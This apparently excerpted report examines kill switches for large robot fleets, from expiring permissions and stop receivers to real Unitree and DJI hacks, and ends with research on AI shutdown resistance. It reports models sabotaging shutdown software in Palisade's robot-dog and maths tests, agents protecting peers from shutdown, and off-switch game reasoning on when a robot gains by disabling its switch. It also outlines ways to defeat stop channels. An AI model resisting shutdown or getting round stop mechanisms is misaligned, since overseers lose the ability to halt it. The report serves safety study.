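If the renewal service failed for two hours, no robots would stop falsely if they had 24-hour permissions and renewed them every hour. If they renewed them only at expiry, about 8,300 of the 100,000 robots would stop, and if permissions lasted an hour or less, all of them would. Petrie recommends that chip licences last for days, so that operators have time to restore communications or even deliver new licences on storage devices. That may be reasonable for chips if the main worry is a long training run, but a hostile robot could do a lot of harm in a day.

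If permissions expire quickly, a cloud fault like the one suspected in Wuhan could interrupt the renewal service and stop every robot in the world. Several independent renewal services would make this less likely, but for a shutdown, the keyholders would have to be sure that every service had stopped renewing permissions.

Keyholders also could not rely on using long permissions in normal times and switching to short ones when trouble started, because an AI that controlled a robot's network connection could refuse the new permission and keep the old one until it expired.

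Combining the two designs makes more sense. With 24-hour permissions renewed hourly, ending renewals would leave 100,000 robots running for an average of 23.5 hours each, or 2.35 million robot-hours in total. If a stop order also halted 99% of them immediately, the remaining 1,000 would run for about 23,500 robot-hours. However, combining the designs would not prevent false stops, since either mechanism could cause one.

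### Operating licences for AI chips

The main precedent for expiring permissions comes from proposals to control AI chips. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published an influential one called *Secure, Governable Chips*. It proposed a security module on each data-centre AI chip that would block the chip unless it had an up-to-date operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The main purpose was to enforce American export controls by making smuggled chips useless.

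CNAS pointed out that some commercial hardware already uses such licences and that leading AI chips have many of the necessary parts, but these products don't usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker who can take the chip apart. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

Later proposals were more specific. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. Petrie proposes putting thousands of independent security circuits on each chip, each controlling a small but essential function. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Even 10,000 circuits would occupy about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

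Nearly three years after the CNAS report, operating licences for AI chips are still a proposal. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives controls built into chips its lowest rating for technological readiness, meaning that not even working prototypes exist. CNAS was more optimistic and stressed how many of the parts exist. The two judgements are compatible, because a chip can have most of the parts without anyone having built a licence system that resists a determined attacker.

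The US Congress is closer to requiring location tracking in chips than a way to turn them off. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December 2026 the Chip Security Act cleared its last hurdle for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the act would help the government find smuggled chips but not disable them.

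A June version of the act, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), stated that nothing in it directed the government to require a kill switch. It also exempted chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. The second exemption would probably cover most computers inside robots.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who supports the act, wants to go further. He earlier told Reuters he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to Infobae, he now intends to propose a licence requirement for operating advanced chips in 2027.

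Even if Congress required operating licences, letting a data centre's licences expire would shut down only the AI that plans for a fleet of robots. Robots with their own motion controllers could still move unless their motors also needed a licence to run.

### A dedicated receiver in every robot

In *Safeguarding Humanity*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, K. G. Lakmal Deshapriya proposes that every robot, including military ones, have a chip that nobody could reprogram after manufacture. The robot's main processor would draw power through that chip, so the manufacturer or owner could turn off the robot by cutting the processor's power. Deshapriya argues that a hostile AI would have to build new robots without the chip, which would give people time to respond.

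The post does not explain how the chip would receive its command. A commenter suggested attaching an antenna directly to it, reserving a radio frequency for the signal, and building enough transmitters to cover the Earth. Robots would need shells that let radio waves through, which would rule out many metals. But a robot could block the signal by wrapping itself in foil or making small, unnoticed changes inside its body.

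The commenter then considered reversing the signal, so that transmitters constantly broadcast a "live" message and robots stop when they no longer receive it. Wrapping a robot in foil would then shut it down, and so would destroying the transmitters. But robots could not work without reception unless they had special permission. A hostile AI might also put a small radio inside the foil and broadcast a fake "live" message. Signatures would prevent it from forging a message but not from replaying a recording of a genuine one, so each broadcast would have to include the time, and each robot would need a trusted clock to check it.

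A shared live signal is simpler than individual permissions because robots only have to receive it. But if every robot accepts the same message, keyholders cannot stop one faulty fleet without stopping all the others. Deshapriya's chip would work better if it triggered the robot's safety circuit instead of cutting power to the main processor, because separate motor controllers might keep carrying out their last command.

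### Telling the AI to stop

Signed orders and expiring permissions bypass the AI. A cheaper approach, requiring no new hardware, would be to show the AI text telling it to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tested this on AI agents that browse the web. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, measures how often text on a web page makes an agent abandon a harmful task.

The researchers gave the agents 550 prompts asking for harmful actions, such as collecting personal data or scanning websites for security holes. Each prompt used one of ten known tricks for getting past a model's safety training. The second web page each agent visited contained a stop text. The agents ran on four standard models (Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6) and on one model with its safety training removed. The researchers also told some agents to ignore any stop text they found.

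Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of text: a manually written command to stop, a legal warning that cited computer-crime laws, a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to trigger a refusal, and AutoGuard. AutoGuard is a hidden message that the researchers developed through automated trial and error to persuade the agent that its task was illegitimate.

The halt rates in the table below are averages across the models and agent types. They count only agents that stopped as soon as they encountered the text, before doing anything harmful, and leave out those that had already refused the task. The last column is from a separate test in which GPT-5.2 agents performed 250 harmless tasks.

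| Stop text | Harmful agents halted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The highest halt rate was 98.1%, for AutoGuard against an image-reading agent running on Grok-4.3. Rates varied widely between models, averaging 46.2% across the four texts for GPT-5.2 agents and 8.9% for Gemma4 agents. The closest match in the experiment to an AI that resists being stopped was an agent instructed to ignore stop texts. AutoGuard halted 16.4% of these agents, and the handwritten command halted 7.7%.

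AutoGuard still halted 39.5% of agents running a model with its safety training removed. The handwritten command halted 36.4%, and the legal warning halted almost none. Lee and colleagues think the first two worked because they looked like messages from a developer, which the model still followed. The legal warning relied on the model avoiding illegal acts, which it no longer did. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences, such as the one between AutoGuard and the handwritten command, may be due to chance.

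KILLBENCH did not test robots, which would probably halt less often than the agents it did test. Every agent that did not refuse immediately was sure to encounter the stop text. A robot might never look at a sign or hear a spoken order, and a program that controls its legs from joint positions does not read at all. The results for image-reading agents do not show whether a robot would notice the text, because those agents received it as part of the web page rather than through a camera.

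The percentages also do not translate directly into the share of robots that would stop. Even if 47% of agents halt across many models and prompts, 100,000 robots running the same model under the same hostile instructions might nearly all stop or nearly all carry on.

Another weakness of text as a stop order is that anyone can write it. In the tests, the texts that halted the most harmful agents also disrupted most of the harmless work, and agents could not check who had written them. If printed words could stop a robot, a prankster with a poster could stop a hospital's robots.

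## Attacks on the robots and on the stop system

Anyone who controls a robot's software can stop it from a distance, steer it, or make it ignore every later order to stop. When security researchers broke into Unitree's robots in September 2025, the demonstration they published only made a robot reboot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. But Andreas Makris, one of the researchers, warned that an attacker could use the same access to plant a program that blocks new firmware. The manufacturer would then be unable to stop that robot with a software update.

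Root access is unrestricted control over a computer's operating system. If a kill switch relies on it, anyone who steals the switch can do far more than stop robots, and attackers who get root access some other way can remove the switch.

### Break-ins since 2025

The Go1, an older Unitree robot dog, came with an undocumented remote-access service called CloudSail that started whenever the robot did. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), warns that anyone with a valid key to the service could take complete control of a Go1 over the internet and use the robot to enter its owner's network. CyberInsider reported that all three versions of the Go1 had the service, including the one for research institutions. The advisory doesn't describe an attack spreading from one robot to another, but an attacker with a valid key would hardly need that, because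 the service already gives access over the internet.

Makris and another researcher, Kevin Finisterre, published the CloudSail flaw in March 2025, and Unitree cancelled the known key two days later. The service stayed on the robots, so the flaw would return if the company issued another key. Owners can prevent this by disabling the service on the robot.

The September 2025 attack, UniPwn, worked only within Bluetooth range but affected more models: the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. It exploited a flaw in the Bluetooth feature that connects a new robot to its owner's Wi-Fi, and gave the attacker root access. The four models share firmware, according to the official record of the flaw from MITRE (2025), an American non-profit that catalogues software vulnerabilities. The Bluetooth encryption keys were also identical in every robot, so anyone who extracted them from one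 robot could use them on all the others (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025, *Cybersecurity AI*).

The researchers said that a hijacked robot could search for others nearby and take them over without human help. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack in which someone seizes a robot during a hostage situation and walks it towards other robots to infect them. Neither AHA! nor IEEE Spectrum reports a test of robots infecting one another. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's technical impact as "total" but marked the attack as not automatable, so it is unclear how easily the attack would have spread.

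Unitree was slow to fix UniPwn. The researchers first wrote to the company in May 2025, and according to AHA!, Unitree indicated in July that a fix might take years. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! checked on 7 October and found that recent updates still had not fixed the flaw.

In early 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. The servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and see maps of people's homes. TechSpot reported that he could also steer them. His access didn't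 have to spread from one vacuum to another, because DJI's servers were already connected to all of them.

DJI sent out two automatic updates, on 8 and 10 February. A week later, the drone news site DroneXL (2026) reported that another vulnerability was still open. It also said that DJI's encryption had worked properly and that the fault was in the permissions, which determine what each customer may access.

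UniBLEed, an attack on the G1 that the researcher Olivier Laflamme published on 27 August 2026, exploited another permissions failure. Each robot now seems to have had its own Bluetooth key, which was an improvement on the shared keys that UniPwn exploited, but Unitree's servers would release a robot's key to customers who did not own that robot. With the key and flaws in the robot's Bluetooth software, an attacker within range could gain root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a Spanish government record, lists all G1 EDU firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

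*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reported Laflamme's warning that an attacker could disable a G1's collision detection, replace its AI models or walk it out of a factory. The robot weighs about 40 kg, so a collision could seriously hurt a child. Laflamme also said that the attack could pass from one G1 to the next indefinitely, but he tried it on only two robots in the same room. In a warehouse, some robots might have different firmware or stay out of Bluetooth range, which could limit the spread.

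Unitree corrected the ownership check on its servers by early August and paid Laflamme $5,000. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any firmware release fixed the Bluetooth flaws inside the robot. HOL's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, still showed no reported fix on 11 October.

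Flaws in the robots themselves went unfixed for longer than flaws in the servers, which the companies could correct for every customer at once. But a single mistake in a server also exposes the most robots. At a Chaos Computer Club congress in December 2025, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao reported that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service had let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

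An attacker can also use a hijacked robot to target the manufacturer's servers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI hacking agent on a G1's own processor. The agent found the manufacturer's servers and prepared attacks on them, which the researchers did not carry out. If a manufacturer sent stop orders through those servers, a single compromised robot could threaten the manufacturer's ability to stop the whole fleet.

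All of these attackers were researchers or curious owners. In July 2026 the US communications regulator barred most new foreign-made mobile robots from the American market, citing CloudSail, UniPwn and the household case, but identified no active hacking campaign against robots in use, according to The Hacker News.

Researchers study Unitree's robots mostly because they are cheap and easy to buy, Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum, so the company's prominence in this record does not show that its robots are the least secure. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, found at least one commercial platform with no published independent audit and no disclosed flaws, which may mean that the platform is secure or that nobody has looked for flaws.

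### A separate safety controller

One defence is a second, simpler computer that can stop the motors and that the main computer cannot rewrite. Agility Robotics, an American company, has put one in its humanoid Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that an earlier version relied on a safety controller outside the robot, and that communication problems could make the robot fall. The new controller is on board and can intervene when the main system has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

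The G1 has no such controller, as a Siemens team found when it built a safety system for the robot (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*). The team connected an emergency stop button and a light curtain to a certified safety controller beside the robot. That controller sent stop messages over a certified wireless link to a program on the G1's ordinary computer, which then sent the walking software a request to halt. A hijacker with root access to that computer could discard the messages.

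The Siemens system also halted the robot when messages stopped. The researchers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and every time the G1 stopped and kept its balance in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. In effect, the robot had permission to move that expired within a fifth of a second unless renewed. This is encouraging evidence that a humanoid can stop quickly without falling when it loses its signal. However, the timer that detected the loss ran on the same ordinary computer, so a hijacker could disable that too.

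Even a physically separate controller can be vulnerable if attackers are able to reprogram it. In 2017, malware called TRITON reprogrammed the safety controllers of an industrial plant. According to the security company Nozomi Networks, the controllers entered a failed state and automatically shut down the process, so the attack caused a false stop.

According to Cisco, these controllers accept new programs only when a person turns a physical key to "program". This is a good defence, but Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* found that the key had been left in that position during the attack and that the controller was connected to the plant's operations network, against standard practice. If technicians forgot to turn the key back on 1% of 100,000 robots, 1,000 safety controllers would be open to rewriting.

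Trend Micro did not consider TRITON a scalable attack, because its makers had to tailor it to one type of controller and probably needed a unit to study. These obstacles protect robots less, because anyone can buy a G1 for about $20,000 and apply what they learn to thousands of identical machines.

A controller that nobody can rewrite would block this kind of attack, but the manufacturer could not fix its bugs either. DJI fixed its vulnerability within days only because it could change its software remotely. The safest arrangement is probably a program small enough for engineers to test exhaustively, on a chip that a technician must replace by hand to change the program. Replacing the chips in 100,000 robots would take months, so a serious bug would remain in some of them for that long.

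### Cutting the power and checking the firmware

In a Siemens reference design for factory machines, two monitored contactors (heavy electrical switches) cut the power to the motors. Ding and colleagues cite a dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for the pair, or about one failure in 79,000 years. They left contactors out of the G1 system because a walking robot would fall if its motors lost power, even though contactors would have been the hardest part for a hijacker to defeat.

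A compromise would be to delay the cut-off by a few seconds so that a legged robot can sit down first. But if the main computer operates the cut-off, or can keep postponing it, the switch protects only against accidents.

Signed firmware addresses the problem earlier, because the robot runs only software that carries the manufacturer's signature. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of 39 attacks on humanoids and 35 defences, concludes that most humanoids still use unsigned firmware. Encrypting the firmware is not enough on its own. In February 2026 NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, recorded that outsiders could alter Unitree's encrypted updates and that all the company's current robots might then accept them. There was no publicly known way to install such an update without the owner noticing.

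But signatures would not have stopped UniBLEed, which exploited mistakes in Unitree's genuine software, or kept out CloudSail, which Unitree installed itself. Attackers can also steal the signing key or insert code into the software before the manufacturer signs it, and every robot would then accept the attackers' code as authentic. Surve and colleagues list this as a way to infect whole fleets.

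Hostile firmware could also send a false acknowledgement of a stop order or mislead people nearby. Surve and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered the unsigned firmware of an industrial robot's handheld controller so that its screen misled the operator about what the robot was doing.

### When the attacker has the robot

Humanoids work among strangers who can touch them, unlike factory robots, which stand behind fences and locked doors. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* reports that debugging ports inside the Go2 let researchers copy and replace its firmware. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found exposed debugging connectors on the G1. *How secure are robots?*, an interview from ZHAW, a Swiss university that owns a research G1, mentions that someone could physically open the robot's network ports. ZHAW never leaves the robot unattended and locks it away after use.

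Owners have even better access than thieves. According to the ZHAW interview, the university could remove the G1's Bluetooth hardware or disable its software to protect against UniPwn. It could remove a stop receiver just as easily. Owners may also want abilities that the manufacturer has blocked. Qu and his colleagues modified the software of a consumer G1 to unlock movements that Unitree had forbidden, and someone who makes changes like these may disable the robot's stop circuit in the process.

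Tamper detection makes such changes harder. Surve and colleagues describe a mesh of fine conductive tracks around a circuit. Drilling or cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and the circuit shuts down. Hardware protection can resist skilled attempts to break it. Mayoral-Vilches tried more than 500 times to decode a layer of the G1's encryption that depends on the individual machine, and failed. However, that layer protected configuration files, which an attacker does not need to read to make the motors run.

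The attacker could leave the mesh intact and replace the whole protected module. To prevent this, each motor controller could require cryptographic proof that the original module was still present. The attacker would then have to replace the motor controllers too, which would take almost ten hours at 20 minutes for each of the 29 joints in a G1's body, and would also have to buy the parts. Petrie's idea of spreading thousands of small locks across an AI chip works on the same principle. But sensitive tamper detection might also shut a robot down after an ordinary fall, and repair workers would need authorised access, which attackers could steal.

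Physical attacks are slow because somebody has to work on each robot. Suppose bypassing the stop circuit takes one person two hours. A gang of ten could convert 40 robots in an eight-hour day, which is dangerous but a tiny share of 100,000. Remote attacks have no such limit, so a design that forces attackers to open each robot greatly reduces how many they can convert, even if they can eventually get in.

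Robots that can repair other robots would weaken this protection. If every converted robot spent two hours converting another, the number would double every two hours, and one robot could convert a warehouse of 50 in 12 hours. With one-hour permissions, the first robot would stop before it finished its first conversion. With 24-hour permissions renewed every hour, all 50 would be converted about half a day before their permissions expired. It is unclear whether today's humanoids could do such delicate work, and they would need tools and spare parts. A hostile AI could also start converting robots long before anyone ordered a shutdown, and a removed security chip could keep renewing its permission from a shelf, so the keyholders would notice nothing.

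Inspectors could look for opened casings and missing parts. Manufacturers could track who buys replacement motor controllers. Both measures work better against someone slowly converting thousands of robots than against someone converting a few dozen in a private building.

### One switch, one target

A universal switch would give criminals and enemy states a single target that affects every robot, whereas today they would have to break into each manufacturer separately. An extortionist could threaten to halt the robots in every hospital, and a government could stop another country's warehouse robots just before a war. People with legitimate access might also abuse the switch. The Hacker News mentions a foreign manufacturer that remotely disabled power inverters, which convert the current from solar panels, after a dispute with its American distributor.

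A stop channel that can only stop robots would limit the damage from stolen keys. A thief could cause a false stop, but could not use the channel to make 100,000 humanoids attack anyone, spy on their owners or install new software.

A channel designed for a narrow purpose can still give an attacker wider control. UniPwn and UniBLEed both exploited Bluetooth features for setting up Wi-Fi, which should never have been able to move a robot's legs. The wiring therefore has to limit what the channel can do. The separate stop receiver would have a single output, a line to the safety circuit that carries only "run" or "stop". A hacker who took over the receiver completely could stop the robot or block a genuine stop, but could not send movement commands to the motors. Someone would have to restart the robot in person, which would slow recovery but leave no remote restart command to forge.

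The receiver would also have to reject fake orders. At the same congress as the Unitree researchers, Manuel Rábade discussed the radio alert system that North American authorities use for emergencies. Mexico uses it for earthquake warnings, which more than 30 million people rely on. He said that faking these alerts is far easier than most people expect. If a stop channel had the same weakness, anyone with a suitable transmitter could halt the robots in range. The signed orders described earlier would prevent this unless the attacker had stolen the keys.

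Even with these precautions, a false stop could be serious. The American officials who cited the inverter dispute also cited a warning from the Texas grid operator that, in the worst case, interference with inverters could rapidly collapse the grid, even if an attacker only switched devices off. Robots do not yet have a comparable role, but once they do, an attacker could trigger the stop at the worst moment or repeat it after every recovery.

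Splitting the switch among regions would limit the damage a thief could do with one set of keys. If ten regions each controlled a tenth of the robots, a stolen regional key would stop 10% of them. But a global shutdown would need all ten regions to act. If each region independently had a 95% chance of acting within an hour, the chance that all ten would do so is about 60%.

Another reply to the objection is that robots are already exposed to worse attacks than a false stop. The flaw in Unitree's cloud put every online G1 at risk of a complete takeover. A stop-only receiver would create a new target, but it would give attackers less power than the existing connections do. Building the kill switch from those connections would be cheaper, but it would give more people and systems access to a channel that can also steer the robots.

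A separate receiver would also resolve a conflict between protecting robots and stopping them. Mayoral-Vilches advises Unitree owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. That is sensible protection against hijackers, but it also prevents the robot from receiving a stop order over the internet. With a separate receiver, owners could cut every other connection and the keyholders could still stop the robot.

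## Whether the AI in control would resist

Human hijackers resist a stop order because they still have a use for the robots. An AI could resist for a similar reason, without hostility or any fear of death, because it cannot finish its task if people switch it off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a machine that has to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with almost any other goal, such as curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi, has the same reason to disable its off switch.

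The argument applies only to agents that can plan ahead and understand what the switch does. A simple robot vacuum has a task but cannot work out that someone is about to interrupt it. The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about its task. An agent that cared about what people want might let them switch it off, and a simple mathematical model shows when it would.

### The off-switch game

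*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot wants to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows U exactly. The robot can act immediately and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing its plan and waiting for the human to either allow the action, which is worth U, or switch the robot off, which is worth 0.

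A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average weighted by probability. Without the human's judgement, the robot can only choose whichever is better on average, acting or switching off. The gain from deferring is therefore:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot leaves its switch alone and lets the human decide, the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. That is 6 more than the robot's best alternative, switching itself off.

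If the robot is certain that U is +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, deferring is worth less than acting. The table also includes a robot that is 99% sure its action is good, and a human who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| What the robot believes | Value of acting | Value of deferring, human never errs | Value of deferring, human errs 10% of the time |
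|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −20 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The robot that is 60% sure should defer unless the human errs more than about 43% of the time. The robot that is 99% sure does better by disabling its switch if the human errs more than 2% of the time. People would sometimes want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

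A global stop order is uncomfortably close to the toddler case. The keyholders would be stopping 100,000 robots at once without knowing what each one was doing. A robot halfway through lifting a patient could conclude, perhaps correctly, that stopping would be a mistake. In the game, a robot has no reason to defer to a human whose decision carries no information about U. A stop order does carry some information, because it indicates that something is wrong with the robots in general, but a very confident robot might give it little weight.

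Designers could make robots less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots more uncertain than the evidence justifies are less useful, especially when they have many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. A robot that is too certain has less reason to let a human it considers irrational shut it down, while one that is too uncertain wastes the human's time by deferring too often.

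The game also covers only a single decision, and the robot can learn about U only from the human's choice. A robot with other sources of information might do better by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) shows that agents that would each accept shutdown on their own can fail to accept it as a group.

But the game's most important assumption here is that the robot wants what is best for the human, which a hostile AI by definition does not. If the AI values an action for its own reasons, it learns nothing useful from the human's objection, and waiting for permission only risks a refusal. The game is useful for designing robots that cooperate with a shutdown, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation from an AI whose goals have already gone wrong.

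### An AI that wants to be switched off

Conitzer proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal and giving it a second goal, such as answering questions, to pursue if it could not get itself switched off. A weak AI would be unable to shut itself down, so it would do the useful work. An AI powerful enough to be dangerous would be able to reach the switch, and would use it. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

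In his design, the AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, with a simple, reliable shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to break out of it, while the outer one is as strong as possible. For example, developers worried about an AI gaining unrestricted access to the internet can set up a web page that shuts the AI down when it visits. An AI that gained such access would go straight to that page.

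Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, had already suggested a version in which people remove barriers to shutdown once the AI has completed tasks for them, so the AI would work in order to be shut down.

Conitzer acknowledges that the AI might shut itself down by destroying everything around it, or first create other powerful AIs to make sure it stayed off. It might postpone shutdown while it rearranged the world to guarantee success. Training might also give it a different goal from the one its developers intended. Even an AI that shut itself down cleanly could do harm if people had come to depend on it.

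People could also defeat the purpose. If an AI kept switching itself off, its developers might simply make the button harder to reach and start it again. Conitzer sketches a proof that the scheme would prevent anyone from ever building a dangerous AI, but it needs four strong assumptions:

- Every dangerous level of ability lies above a lower level that is enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
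- Developers fully test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI immediately presses the button.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

The idea is even harder to apply to robots. A humanoid with the goal of being shut down would press its own off button as soon as it started up. If it couldn't reach the button, it would have a reason to make people press it. *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, a forum version of the earlier proposal, argues that this incentive to manipulate people is not very serious. It looks more serious when the AI has a body, because a robot could quickly get itself switched off by threatening a bystander.

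### A robot dog and its shutdown button

Experiments can show what current models do, whatever their goals. The most relevant is *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* by Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation. The researchers gave a large language model control of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room. The model could see through the dog's camera and send movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would switch the dog off at its next action.

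When the model saw someone press the button, it sometimes interfered, for example by altering the software that handled the shutdown. This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made interference less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

Ten physical trials are too few for a reliable rate, since three out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The experiment does show that a model able to change the software behind a stop button may do so without being told to resist. It does not show that an AI could defeat a real emergency stop, because this button worked only through software that the model could change.

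The test followed earlier ones in software. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. Xataka On's *OpenAI Just Demonstrated That AI Systems No Longer Obey Unconditionally* lists the results for 100 runs per model. When told to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's Codex-mini sabotaged it in 12 runs, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one, while every Claude, Gemini and Grok model tested complied. Without that instruction, o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three.

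Palisade then tried stronger wording. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes one prompt, which told the model that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance usually fell but often did not disappear. According to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*, xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 92.6% of runs at first and in 72% after a clear instruction to comply. When the researchers moved the instruction to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, the rate rose to 97%. This result is hard to explain because models are supposed to give the system prompt more weight. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reported that models also resisted more often when told they would never run again.

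### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation of the maths tests. The models had received two conflicting orders, to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from doing so. The researchers built a similar test and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before each action.

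They ran each version 1,000 times. They defined compliance strictly, requiring the model to ask for the next problem immediately, knowing this would trigger the shutdown. Submitting its answers early or looking around the computer counted as a failure, even if the model did not sabotage anything.

| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
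| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. If these models had a strong drive to survive, the threat of being wiped and replaced should have brought it out. Gemini's written reasoning also suggested that it often doubted the situation was real. In the version without an instruction, a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply included reasoning that getting around the shutdown might be the actual puzzle.

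Google DeepMind concluded that the tests show a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and provide little evidence that models pursue their own agenda. It did not rule out that models have a mild preference for survival.

Clear instructions do not always stop a model from resisting shutdown. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts and found them less effective than its own, so compliance can depend on details of wording that an ordinary operator would not think to test. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), the published version of Palisade's work, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

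A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what the coffee argument predicts, and that it requires no survival drive. A clear instruction may outweigh the model's reason to resist without removing it, and developers cannot write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find. Another commenter agreed in reply that the model was protecting its current task, but saw no evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself.

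Philosophers have also questioned how widely the results apply. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of Palisade's results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It adds that even if some models resist in some situations, this does not by itself show that future models will resist when the result would be a catastrophe.

Google DeepMind probably has the better explanation of why Gemini behaved as it did, but that is only partly reassuring about whether robots could be shut down. A robot that disables its stop button to finish a patrol is as hard to stop as one that does so to survive. Clear instructions also help only if a well-meaning operator writes them. A hijacker could tell the robot to ignore shutdown commands, and a hostile AI would ignore them without being told to.

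### Robots that protect other robots

Several AI agents that communicate with one another may run a fleet of robots. On 23 September 2026, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff published a study of whether agents in such groups would interfere with another agent's shutdown. According to Financial Express, they tested 17 models and found sabotage in 38.3% of the runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

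The study avoided the conflict at the centre of the dispute over Palisade's tests because its agents had no task to finish and were only supposed to explore their environment, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026). The agents interfered more often when the shutdown seemed harder to reverse and when more agents were present, and less often when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. Forbidding interference reduced it but did not end it.

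The sabotage almost disappeared when the task was an unrelated one, but rose again if the task itself triggered the shutdown. Presenting shutdown as routine also reduced the sabotage considerably. Frequent drills might therefore make robots less likely to interfere with a real shutdown, and they would show whether the equipment works. But they would also give a hostile AI chances to study the procedure.

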